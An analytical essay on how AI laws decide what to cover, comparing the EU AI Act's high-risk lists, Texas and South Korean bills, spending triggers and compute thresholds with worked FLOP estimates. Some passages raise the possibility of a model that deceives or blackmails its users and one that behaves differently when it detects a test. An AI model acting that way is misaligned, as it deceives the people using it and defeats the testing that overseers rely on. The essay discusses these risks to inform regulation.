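Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the civil rights groups on this point, although opponents of regulation like to cite them. They approve of regulators focusing on how AI is used rather than how it is developed, but make an exception for transparency requirements. They include such requirements for developers of "high-stakes" systems among the policies that would help however AI turns out. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

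Companies that favour regulating use because they expect it to be lighter may also be disappointed. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating use can be much more onerous than regulating models because it reaches far more people doing far more things, and they cite the EU's AI Act as an example.

### How the EU decides what is high-risk

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, are the most detailed attempt to do what the civil rights groups want. The rules put duties on whoever sells the system and whoever uses it.

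A company first has to determine whether its software is an AI system. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, not every automated decision-making system is one. The simplest of the old regression tools that Narayanan and Kapoor found may therefore fall outside the act, however serious the decisions they are used for.

If the software is an AI system, its intended purpose can make it high-risk in either of the two ways set out in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

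Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale, as they do for many medical devices. For other listed products, including cars and aircraft, the act leaves nearly all the detailed requirements to laws specific to those industries.

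Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The triage classifier comes under essential services and the hiring tool under employment.

Legislators narrowed the product route in July 2026 out of concern that the old definition of a safety component covered more than the risk justified, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The new definition would therefore exclude software that shortens the wait for a lift but still cover software that could make the lift fall.

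A system on the Annex III list can still escape if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights and meets one of four conditions. It must:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into set categories;
- improve the result of work a person has already finished;
- look for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment, unless a person properly reviews it;
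- do preparatory work for an assessment on the list.

None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health or performance at work. The hiring tool almost certainly does this, so its maker could not avoid the rules by calling the ranking "preparatory".

Companies decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exception, as the law firm Freshfields explains. A company that decides it does must write down its reasons before selling the system, show them to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement in November 2025, but the final law kept it. That was sensible, because an authority can't ask for a company's reasons if it doesn't know the system exists.

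### What companies test and who sees the results

The provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks it poses in its intended use and in foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The data must suit the people and the place the system is for, and the provider must look for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination. For the triage classifier, this would mean checking error rates on the kinds of patients it will assess, including children if the hospital treats them.

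The act sets no general pass mark. The provider chooses thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose", much as large developers do under California's SB 53. Technical standards are supposed to make these thresholds more definite, but their delay was one of the reasons legislators gave for amending the act. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider also checks its own compliance without an outside body.

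The results go to different places:

| Information | Authorities | Deployers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test reports | On request | No general right to see it | No |
| Instructions for use, including accuracy and known risks | Yes | Yes | In the EU database for most Annex III uses, but not policing or migration |
| Registration: provider, purpose, status | Yes | Yes | Yes, with similar exceptions |
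| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | No general right to see them | No |
| Impact assessment by a public body using the system | Yes | The deployer writes it | Summary in the database, with similar exceptions |

Deployers get the most useful test information. The provider's instructions must state how accurate the system was in testing and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. A hospital could use them to ask whether the classifier is less accurate for elderly patients. The hospital must also monitor the system in use, which matters because the provider tested it elsewhere.

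Very little test data reaches the public. A rejected applicant could look up the hiring tool's instructions and find an accuracy figure, but would not get the test report, and might not get separate figures for men and women. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the system, and they can ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. Neither duty shows them how the tool treats people like them in general. AI inside products such as medical devices is not listed in the EU database unless it is also on the Annex III list. The EU rules are much stronger on testing than on disclosure, which limits how well outsiders can check companies' claims.

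The rules also start late, because the act mostly exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exemption makes sense for a hiring tool that hasn't ranked any applicants yet, but not for frontier models, which the EU regulates through separate duties.

### Uses that nobody has listed

A list of high-risk uses can include only uses that someone has thought of. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can write one for frontier AI, because a general-purpose model may make possible kinds of scientific, commercial or military activity that don't exist yet, and because most legislators know little about AI development.

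The European Commission can add uses to the EU's high-risk list without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed. It has to consider whether people can opt out, whether they are in a weak position compared with the deployer, and how easily someone can reverse a bad outcome. A simple benefits calculator would meet these criteria as readily as an advanced model. A companion chatbot that gives lonely teenagers emotional advice does not fit any of the eight areas, so covering it as a high-risk use would probably take new legislation.

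Narayanan and Kapoor reply more generally that hospitals, banks and courts adopt new technology slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, so regulators usually have time to respond. For instance, after automated trading appeared to contribute to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading. As of 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no case of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation.

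This is less reassuring about individuals than about institutions. A hospital may take years to buy a triage system, but a nurse can ask a chatbot a triage question tonight. In the flash crash, the new rules came after the damage. The objection shows that a list alone will be late for some uses of general models, but not that a list is useless for triage or hiring, which everybody can already foresee.

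### Faults that begin in training

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main objection is that a deployer can't do much about a fault that began during training. If a model has learned to deceive people, the companies using it usually can't detect this and may be deceived themselves. They argue that it makes little sense to regulate a model's users when the danger is that the model might blackmail them.

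The sepsis tool is a partial answer. Its fault also began in training, with a badly chosen variable, but the failure showed up in use. People could detect it by comparing the tool's alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis, without understanding how the model worked. Hospitals may be better placed than the developer to find errors that are common and easy to recognise afterwards, because they have the patients.

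A law can also put the testing duty on the company that builds the system. The EU does this, and limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or better information. This still leaves a gap, because the start-up with the hiring tool can test whether its rankings favour men but can't easily find out whether the underlying model behaves differently when it detects a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection therefore gives good reason to have frontier rules as well, but little reason to leave the hiring tool untested.

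### Texas and the job advertisement

Businesses' strongest complaint is probably that broad definitions cover trivial uses. Even Narayanan and Kapoor have some sympathy with it, warning that it may be a mistake to call a whole field such as insurance or hiring "high-risk". In insurance, for example, one task may be deciding claims and another may be turning scanned letters into text.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use Texas House Bill 1709, which they describe as the most prominent American proposal of its kind, to illustrate the problem. The bill would have covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", one that materially affects someone's access to things like work, credit, housing or health care. Developers would have had to give deployers a written report on how the system performed. Deployers would have had to write a risk management policy and a yearly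 impact assessment, which the attorney general could demand to see. The bill did not require anyone to publish these documents.

In their example, a small business advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advert, and people who never see it can't apply. The algorithm has therefore arguably made a decision about access to employment, so the business would plausibly have to write an impact assessment for posting the advert. They think the same might be true if the business used a language model to help write the job description.

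The wording of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* makes this less likely than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. The bill exempted small businesses, as they mention elsewhere in the paper, so the example needs a larger employer, such as a national supermarket chain, to post the advert.

Whether a system was a substantial factor depends on which decision is examined. It qualified only if someone considered it in making the decision, it was likely to change the outcome, and it weighed more heavily than any other factor. If the decision is whom to hire, neither the advertising algorithm nor the language model that tidied up the job description qualifies, because interviews and experience count for more. If the decision is who gets to see the vacancy, the algorithm easily qualifies. The bill did not specify which reading was right, and it directed courts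 to interpret it broadly.

Even on the broad reading, the supermarket might not be responsible. The bill defined a deployer as someone who "put into effect" or commercialised a system, which describes the platform running the algorithm better than a customer buying an advert. The bill also risked excluding job applicants altogether by mistake. It listed employment among the decisions it covered, but the "consumers" it protected did not include anyone acting in an "employment context".

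Ball and Ramakrishnan's example therefore rests on a weak reading of the bill, but their worry is reasonable. Cautious companies would have paid lawyers to work through these definitions, and some would have written the assessment just to be safe. An earlier draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* was worse, since it covered any system that was merely a "contributing factor". More careful drafting can fix much of this, either by exempting procedural and preparatory tasks, as the EU does, or by putting the duty on the platform.

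Advertising algorithms are also more important than they sound. In 2022 the US Justice Department settled a case alleging that Meta's algorithms showed housing advertisements to users in a discriminatory way. People can't complain about an advertisement they never saw, so somebody ought to test systems like this.

HB 1709 never left the committee the House referred it to in March 2025, according to BillTrack50. Texas instead passed a narrower law, HB 149, which took effect in January 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI systems with the "sole intent" of infringing constitutional rights, and its ban on discrimination also depends on intent. A start-up has no duty under the new law to find out whether its hiring tool accidentally marks down women. Texas thus moved from the civil rights groups' idea of regulating use to a position much closer to industry's.

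## The case for covering large developers, or for using two tiers

Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise both lists of uses and compute thresholds because they would rather regulate companies. Under their proposal, a company that spends enough on advanced AI would be accountable for all its risky AI work, whichever model is involved.

Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Research counts if it aims at general models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical person. They estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could choose another, count only spending on compute, or combine the spending test with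 a compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal does not cover narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, so it would not help a patient whom the triage classifier ranks incorrectly. It is an alternative to the compute threshold for identifying frontier developers, and a legislature could adopt it alongside a list of high-risk uses.

### Banks and drug makers

American law mostly regulates medicines one product at a time, but many of its rules for banks and insurers apply to the company as a whole. For example, banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the difference by how the risk arises. A drug takes years to develop, and once the pills have shipped, the manufacturer can rarely make them more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes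 can make a safe product risky overnight. Aviation regulators do both, approving companies as well as aircraft.

On this view, frontier AI is more like banking because developers keep changing their models after release and attackers keep finding new ways to trick them. That is true of a chatbot running on its developer's servers, but a model with published weights is more like the pill, because the developer can't monitor or repair the copies other people have downloaded.

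Some risks also involve the company as a whole rather than any one model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build powerful models. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such sabotage.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer with two models. One is a very capable agent from which the developer has removed dangerous biological knowledge, and the other is a weaker model that still has that knowledge. Together they could be dangerous even if neither is dangerous alone, and an assessor who looked at one model at a time could miss the danger.

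Laws with compute thresholds can deal with some of this. California's SB 53 uses a compute threshold to identify frontier developers and requires the large ones to explain how they protect model weights and manage internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing before SB 53 became law, thought a compute trigger with duties on the whole company could be a sensible intermediate step. The trigger therefore determines which companies a law covers but has much less effect on what the law can require of them.

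The company approach has a clearer advantage in deciding when a developer must disclose. California requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so lawyers have to decide what counts as new. Developers often fine-tune, combine or add software to existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require each company to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and on the tests it used. Between reports, it would also have to disclose big decisions likely to add substantial capability or risk. A developer that improved its chatbot through fifty small updates could not avoid reporting by saying none was a new model.

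### Companies that would rather not know

A law could avoid proxies such as compute and spending by covering any developer whose model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to test for such abilities. Suppose two companies have similar models, but only one tests carefully and finds that its model deceives people. That company is covered by the law, and the one that ran no such tests is not. A spending trigger would cover both companies before either had run tests.

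This is a serious problem because the public depends heavily on what the developers find. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that to continue even if independent testing grows a great deal. They do accept that a law might reasonably cover a developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability, if legislators draft the trigger cautiously.

A spending trigger does not remove the incentive that Narayanan and Kapoor described, because a covered company must still publish what it finds and so has a reason not to look. Requiring the company to disclose its tests as well would help, since it would have to admit if it had not looked, but requiring it to run particular tests would help more.

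### DeepSeek and the supermarket

Bommasani and colleagues advise against defining coverage by general features of a company, for two main reasons. First, small companies can build influential and possibly risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small if a law counts employees. Second, such a rule could cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

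Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger meets the second objection well. It counts only spending on developing or training general models, so a supermarket chain with enormous revenue would stay outside the law if it only bought access to a chatbot. A carmaker that spent billions on self-driving software would probably stay outside too, because the software isn't meant for a wide range of intellectual work. The trigger also covers a company with few employees and a very large computing bill. Bommasani and colleagues' warning doesn't apply to a test of AI spending, because they were warning against "customary" measures that ignore how the AI industry works.

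A trigger of $1 billion in yearly spending could still miss companies like DeepSeek. CSIS reports that DeepSeek's R1 model supposedly cost only $6 million, although the experiments leading up to it seem to have cost much more. A yearly total would include those experiments, which a threshold based on the cost of one training run would miss. But $1 billion is more than 160 times R1's reported cost, so a company could plausibly build a similar model and stay well below the trigger. A Michigan bill sets much lower thresholds of $5 million in computing costs for a model and $100 million for all the developer's models over 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had DeepSeek in mind. Lower thresholds would cover more such companies, but they would also weaken Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that regulators should concentrate on a few firms.

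Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They have in mind developers like the small laboratory with the distilled model. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had such models, separate rules could cover those firms. If the models were everywhere, strict controls on owning and using them would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They write that they have no very good answer, and would spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

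Spending does fairly well on the practical tests that Bommasani and colleagues propose for any trigger. A company knows its budget before training starts, and accountants already measure research costs, though they would have to decide how much of a shared data centre's cost to assign to general AI. A private company's figures would be harder for outsiders to check. A developer might also split its spending among several subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and so few firms are near the frontier that an attempt to hide one would be fairly obvious.

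### Matching each trigger to its duty

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to match the trigger to the purpose of the law. If legislators want to protect start-ups, they can exempt companies with little revenue or few employees. If they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they can use results from tests of that ability. If they are worried about widespread harm from adoption, they can look at how many people use a model and for what. Bommasani and colleagues think compute should not be the only trigger, but may work as an easy first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look.

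Applied consistently, this advice leads to more than one trigger, because a law usually has more than one aim. A duty to protect model weights from theft has to begin before release, so its trigger must be something a company can measure early, such as compute or spending. A duty to check whether software scores women lower should depend on whether someone sells it for hiring, and neither trigger would work for the other duty.

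Other proposals reach similar conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, suggests that a law could have several thresholds, and that meeting any one would be enough for coverage. One would measure general capability and the others particular risks, so a narrow but dangerous system could qualify. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, treats frontier regulation as a complement to rules on particular uses.

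Impact triggers are harder to apply to models than to products. The developer of a model, especially one with published weights, may not know whether a bank or a school has built something on it, so a regulator would need another source of information. Bommasani and colleagues also want legislators to make it possible to replace a measure, not just change its value. Congress's FRONTIER Act would allow much less change, since the regulator could only raise its thresholds.

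### How the EU joins models to systems

The EU has the most developed two-tier system, although its high-risk rules do not apply yet. Its rules for models also have levels. According to CSIS, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. According to *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (이 and 남, 2026), the EU gained the power in August 2026 to enforce these rules and impose penalties.

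The AI Act describes the extra duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Companies that sign the code agree to have outsiders evaluate their models, but they can skip this if a model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Industry complained that outside evaluation went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, objected to companies that "grade their own homework".

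Annex XIII of the act lists what the Commission may consider when it designates a model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP:

- the number of parameters and the size of the dataset;
- the cost, time or energy that training took;
- results on benchmarks and other tests of capability;
- the model's reach, measured by registered business users or end users.

The list mixes cost, model and impact triggers, much as Bommasani and colleagues would like. It could cover the small distilled model if somebody noticed it, and the act makes a scientific panel partly responsible for spotting such models and lets it send the regulator a "qualified alert". This flexibility makes the rule less predictable, because a small developer can quickly calculate its compute but can't know whether the Commission will decide that its model is unusually capable.

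The AI Act connects the tiers by requiring model developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do, and to meet their own legal duties. At a minimum, developers must describe the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, licence and training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

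Safety test results are not on that minimum list, although developers of systemic-risk models must include them in the documentation they keep for the AI Office. The start-up with the hiring tool would therefore learn what kind of data the model's developer used, but not necessarily whether the developer had found that the model rates women's CVs lower. The general duty to explain a model's limits might require the developer to disclose this, but a specific requirement would be safer. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that frontier developers could owe relevant information to regulators, downstream developers and users.

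### South Korea's two categories

South Korea's AI Basic Act brought both tiers into force on 22 January 2026, with one set of duties for "high-performance" AI and another for "high-impact" AI. It also set transparency rules for generative AI. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, described South Korea as the first country to formally establish safety requirements for frontier systems. That is true only of national governments, since the EU's duty to test had applied since August 2025.

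The high-performance category starts at 10^26 FLOP, but according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a system must also use cutting-edge technology and present a risk that could significantly affect safety and fundamental rights. Operators of these systems may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report to the government (Cooley, 2026). The three models that CSIS listed above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 all came from American companies, so this tier may not have covered any Korean developer then.

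The definition of high-impact AI sets no minimum amount of compute. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), a column by a lawyer at the Korean firm Yoon & Yang, describes two tests that a company has to apply. The first is whether anyone uses the system in a listed area, such as health care, drinking water, hiring, lending or the assessment of schoolchildren. The second is how serious the effect is, including how often errors might happen and how much a person really intervenes. A car-parts manufacturer that uses software to rank job applicants falls within the hiring area, whatever its industry. Software that only corrects spelling in CVs probably fails the second test. Having a manager approve each ranking would not help the manufacturer much if the manager simply accepted the software's output.

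| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line for the strictest model duties | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | 10^26 FLOP, plus advanced technology and serious risk |
| High-impact test | Intended use on a list, or a safety role in certain products | Use in a listed area, plus a serious effect |
| Who first decides whether a system is high-impact | The provider | The AI business, which can ask the ministry to confirm |
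| Start of duties on powerful models | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Start of duties on high-impact systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 |

Korean companies have found the high-impact category hard to apply. By late September 2026, the science ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries about the act, and 117 of them asked whether a system was high-impact, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Only the transparency rules drew more queries. These companies were asking whether the rules covered them at all, though some confusion is normal in a law's first year and a query does not mean a company broke the law. A Hanyang University law professor told the newspaper that binding legislation should define what counts as a serious effect, because people can judge this differently.

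The act may also miss a bank that builds its own software to assess loan applications. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's summary of the act, a developer "develops and provides" AI, and a deployer uses a developer's AI to provide products or services. The bank provides loans but uses the software only internally. At a seminar covered by 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned that the bank might argue it is neither a developer nor a deployer. Applicants might then never be told that AI had assessed them, even though the act names loan screening as an example of high-impact use. Kang did not claim that the argument was right, and asked for a clearer definition. The EU avoids this problem by also treating a company that builds a system for its own use as a provider.

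The act's two tiers have not settled the argument about scope, and Korean legislators are already trying to extend both. One bill from August 2026 would let the government designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors think the current rules for such models are inadequate. Another bill would add AI that assigns work or manages employees to the high-impact list. Both were among nine amendment bills that members introduced between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026).

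### Overlap, double reporting and gaps

Two tiers can cover the same product twice. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system could be both high-performance and high-impact, and so face two sets of requirements. If a frontier developer in Korea sold its own system for screening loans, it would need to manage risks and protect users under both. It would make sense to accept one document where the contents are the same. But testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack has little in common with testing whether it refuses loans unfairly, so combining those assessments in one file would save little work.

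Critics also doubt that the paperwork makes anyone safer. Before South Korea's AI act took effect, *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, criticized its broad definitions, its blunt compute threshold, and its reliance on reports about process instead of checks on performance. The last criticism is fair for any rule, with one tier or two, that requires a risk plan but no measure of how often the system is wrong.

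The same incident may have to be reported twice. Suppose a hospital in the EU uses a triage assistant built on a frontier model, and a patient dies after the assistant gives a bad answer. Under the code of practice, the model's developer would have ten days to report a death linked to its model. Once the high-risk rules apply, the assistant's maker would also have to report the death to a national authority. Duplicate reporting has some value, because the AI Office might notice that several products built on one model were failing in the same way, which no single hospital supplier could see. A shared form would keep that benefit with less work.

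Other regulators may add their own requirements. In November 2026 Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of Korea's national AI strategy committee, promised common guidelines, centred on the AI Basic Act, for ministries that write or amend laws affecting AI. *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (조, 2026) reports that the guidelines aim to make the rules predictable for companies.

Gaps are more dangerous than duplication because nobody complains about a test that each company thought the other had done. The start-up with the hiring tool may assume that the model's developer has checked for bias. The developer may have tested for bias only in general conversation, assuming that anyone ranking job applicants would run their own checks. Both could be following their own rules. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at Korea's National Assembly Research Service, raised a related problem at the seminar that 김 covered.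 A model may work when its developer supplies it but go wrong after further training or an update. Jeong thinks the AI Basic Act includes too little about how developers and operators should share responsibility.

Contracts can close part of the gap. The Yoon & Yang column advises companies that buy AI to secure a right to the developer's own assessment and the documents behind it. A large bank may be able to insist on that, but a thirty-person start-up that rents access to a frontier model on standard terms probably can't. A two-tier law would have to give the start-up a right to the relevant test results and to a warning before the model changes.

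## Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

The EU, South Korea and the American states all use training compute to decide which developers owe the strictest duties. That makes sense only if the models above the compute threshold are the ones that could do the most harm. Disclosures in late 2026 gave good reason to doubt that they are, though the other ways of measuring a model have problems too.

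### Counting the operations

The usual formula for training compute is C ≈ 6 × P × D, but for many large models P should include only the active parameters. Developers often divide a model into groups of parameters called experts and use only a few groups for each token, so the idle groups add almost nothing to training compute.

For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, this gives:

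6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a quarter of California's threshold. The EU would presume the model poses systemic risk and require its developer to test it, while California would require no report on it.

Counting the wrong parameters can change the answer. If the same model had a trillion parameters in total, someone who counted them all would get 1.2 × 10^26 operations and place it above both thresholds.

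Companies rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders guess. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would suit a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. The formula gives the same total, but nobody outside the company knows whether 120 is right, and a ratio of 60 would halve the total.

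### Claude models below California's line

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. The 10^26 figure includes training after the first stage, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong post.

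Anthropic had expected to pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold. In March 2025, it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (recorded in Willison, 2025).

The disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic falls outside SB 53. The act covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the compute threshold, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from outside the companies, argued in a reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations.

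The compute threshold does matter for individual models. SB 53 requires transparency reports and summaries of risk assessments only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic could release a Claude model below that threshold, even one that advanced the frontier, without publishing either. The company publishes safety tests anyway, but by choice. A competitor that matched Anthropic's models without ever training one above the threshold would have no duties under the act.

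The compute line also picked the weaker of two models in one clear case. CSIS counted OpenAI's GPT-4.5 among the three models above 10^26 in May 2026, but not the same company's o3. Yet o3 scored 149 on a capability index that Kaplan used and GPT-4.5 scored 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. If Nesov is right about Mythos, compute did pick out the model with the best-documented dangerous ability of the year. But a law needs to do better than that when several runs that look weaker can produce stronger models.

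The episode also weakens the claim that outsiders can check compute. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but after the disclosure he thought several of them probably took less than 10^26. He explains this partly by suggesting that Anthropic may have trained them in a more precise number format, in which chips perform fewer operations per second. SB 53 counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so two runs that keep the same chips busy for the same time can have different totals.

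### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the improvement at about sixfold a year. On that estimate, a capability that takes C operations today takes C ÷ 6^t after t years, and the time for a tenfold fall is:

t = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

By then, a developer could match a model at California's line with a run at the EU's line.

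California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. On 7 December 2026, a little over 14 months later, a bill called AB 1 proposed lowering the law's compute threshold tenfold. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would have risen more than eightfold over that period, so most of the reduction would only return the threshold to the level of capability it represented when SB 53 passed.

President Biden's executive order used the 10^26 figure in October 2023, before SB 53 did. If the sixfold rate had held since, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP then would take only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026. A legislature that kept lowering its threshold to cover the same capability would soon be supervising many small developers, and would lose the main attraction of frontier rules.

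These calculations are rough. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some techniques save compute only in large training runs. In his made-up example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A small laboratory may therefore gain less than sixfold. The starting point also matters, because it is easier to catch up with a model whose developer used compute wastefully.

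Nesov's own guess about one model implies a smaller saving. If Fable took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, he thinks methods that became available in 2026 would reduce the compute needed for an equivalent model to about 10^26 FLOP. Even a threefold saving would move many models below a compute threshold.

Companies can also change what they do to stay below a compute threshold. SB 27, another California bill from December 2026, would limit the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but fear that companies would do their research with smaller models instead. They think a new model below the threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that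 companies could still use under a delay of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

### What the total leaves out

The formula covers pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well. SB 53 counts the compute used for this second stage and any fine-tuning, but an outsider who applies the formula to the pretraining data will miss that compute.

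The missing amount could be large. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model writes 20 trillion tokens of practice answers and learns from all of them. Writing takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and learning takes about six. Together they add 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than pretraining used.

Including reinforcement learning in the total solves only part of the problem, because an operation in one stage may add much more capability than an operation in the other. Models can differ in capability even when they have similar pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, as oaoage reports, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127, while o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length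 before answering, scored 142.5.

These pairs fit a wider pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. This timing is what one would expect if developers had found a way to improve capability with less compute than pretraining requires, though it doesn't prove the cause.

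None of these totals include the compute used when people run a model. A model that works longer on a question often answers it better, and a company with plenty of chips can also run many copies at once. Epoch AI tries to capture the upper end of what a model can do, so its index uses the best result across settings such as thinking effort, while the legal total is the same whichever setting the user picks.

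Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large model's answers, leaves another gap. SB 53 counts the compute that a developer spends modifying an earlier model, but a distilled model trained from scratch is arguably a new model, so the large model's compute would not count toward its total. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly by distillation from a Mythos model. Whether or not he is right, a company could keep a model above 10^26 for internal use and sell a smaller one distilled from it. The state would receive confidential summaries about risks from internal use, but the law would not require a public report on the smaller model.

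Synthetic data makes it harder to compare compute totals between jurisdictions. The EU counts the compute used to generate private training text, which roughly doubled the total for the small distilled model in the earlier example. SB 53 does not mention such text, so a developer could defend two different figures for the same model. Lifland and colleagues see a similar weakness in SB 27, which lets each developer choose how to measure its operations. They expect companies to pick the method that makes the share that goes to research look smallest.

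### Is 10^25 too low?

Other critics worry that a compute threshold will catch too many companies. A federal safety bill that Anthropic wrote, which was circulating in Congress in October 2026, treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for companies really at the frontier.

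A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $14 million. This assumes that a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of it, so that the run takes about 7 million chip-hours, and that each chip-hour costs $2. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and more of them will be able to as chips improve. But most start-ups rent access to someone else's large model instead of training their own, as the start-up with the hiring tool does, and a company that trains nothing cannot exceed a training-compute threshold.

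"Most of Silicon Valley" is therefore an exaggeration unless the law also counts compute that other people used. For example, if a start-up spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model that was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it might count as the developer of a frontier model under a careless definition.

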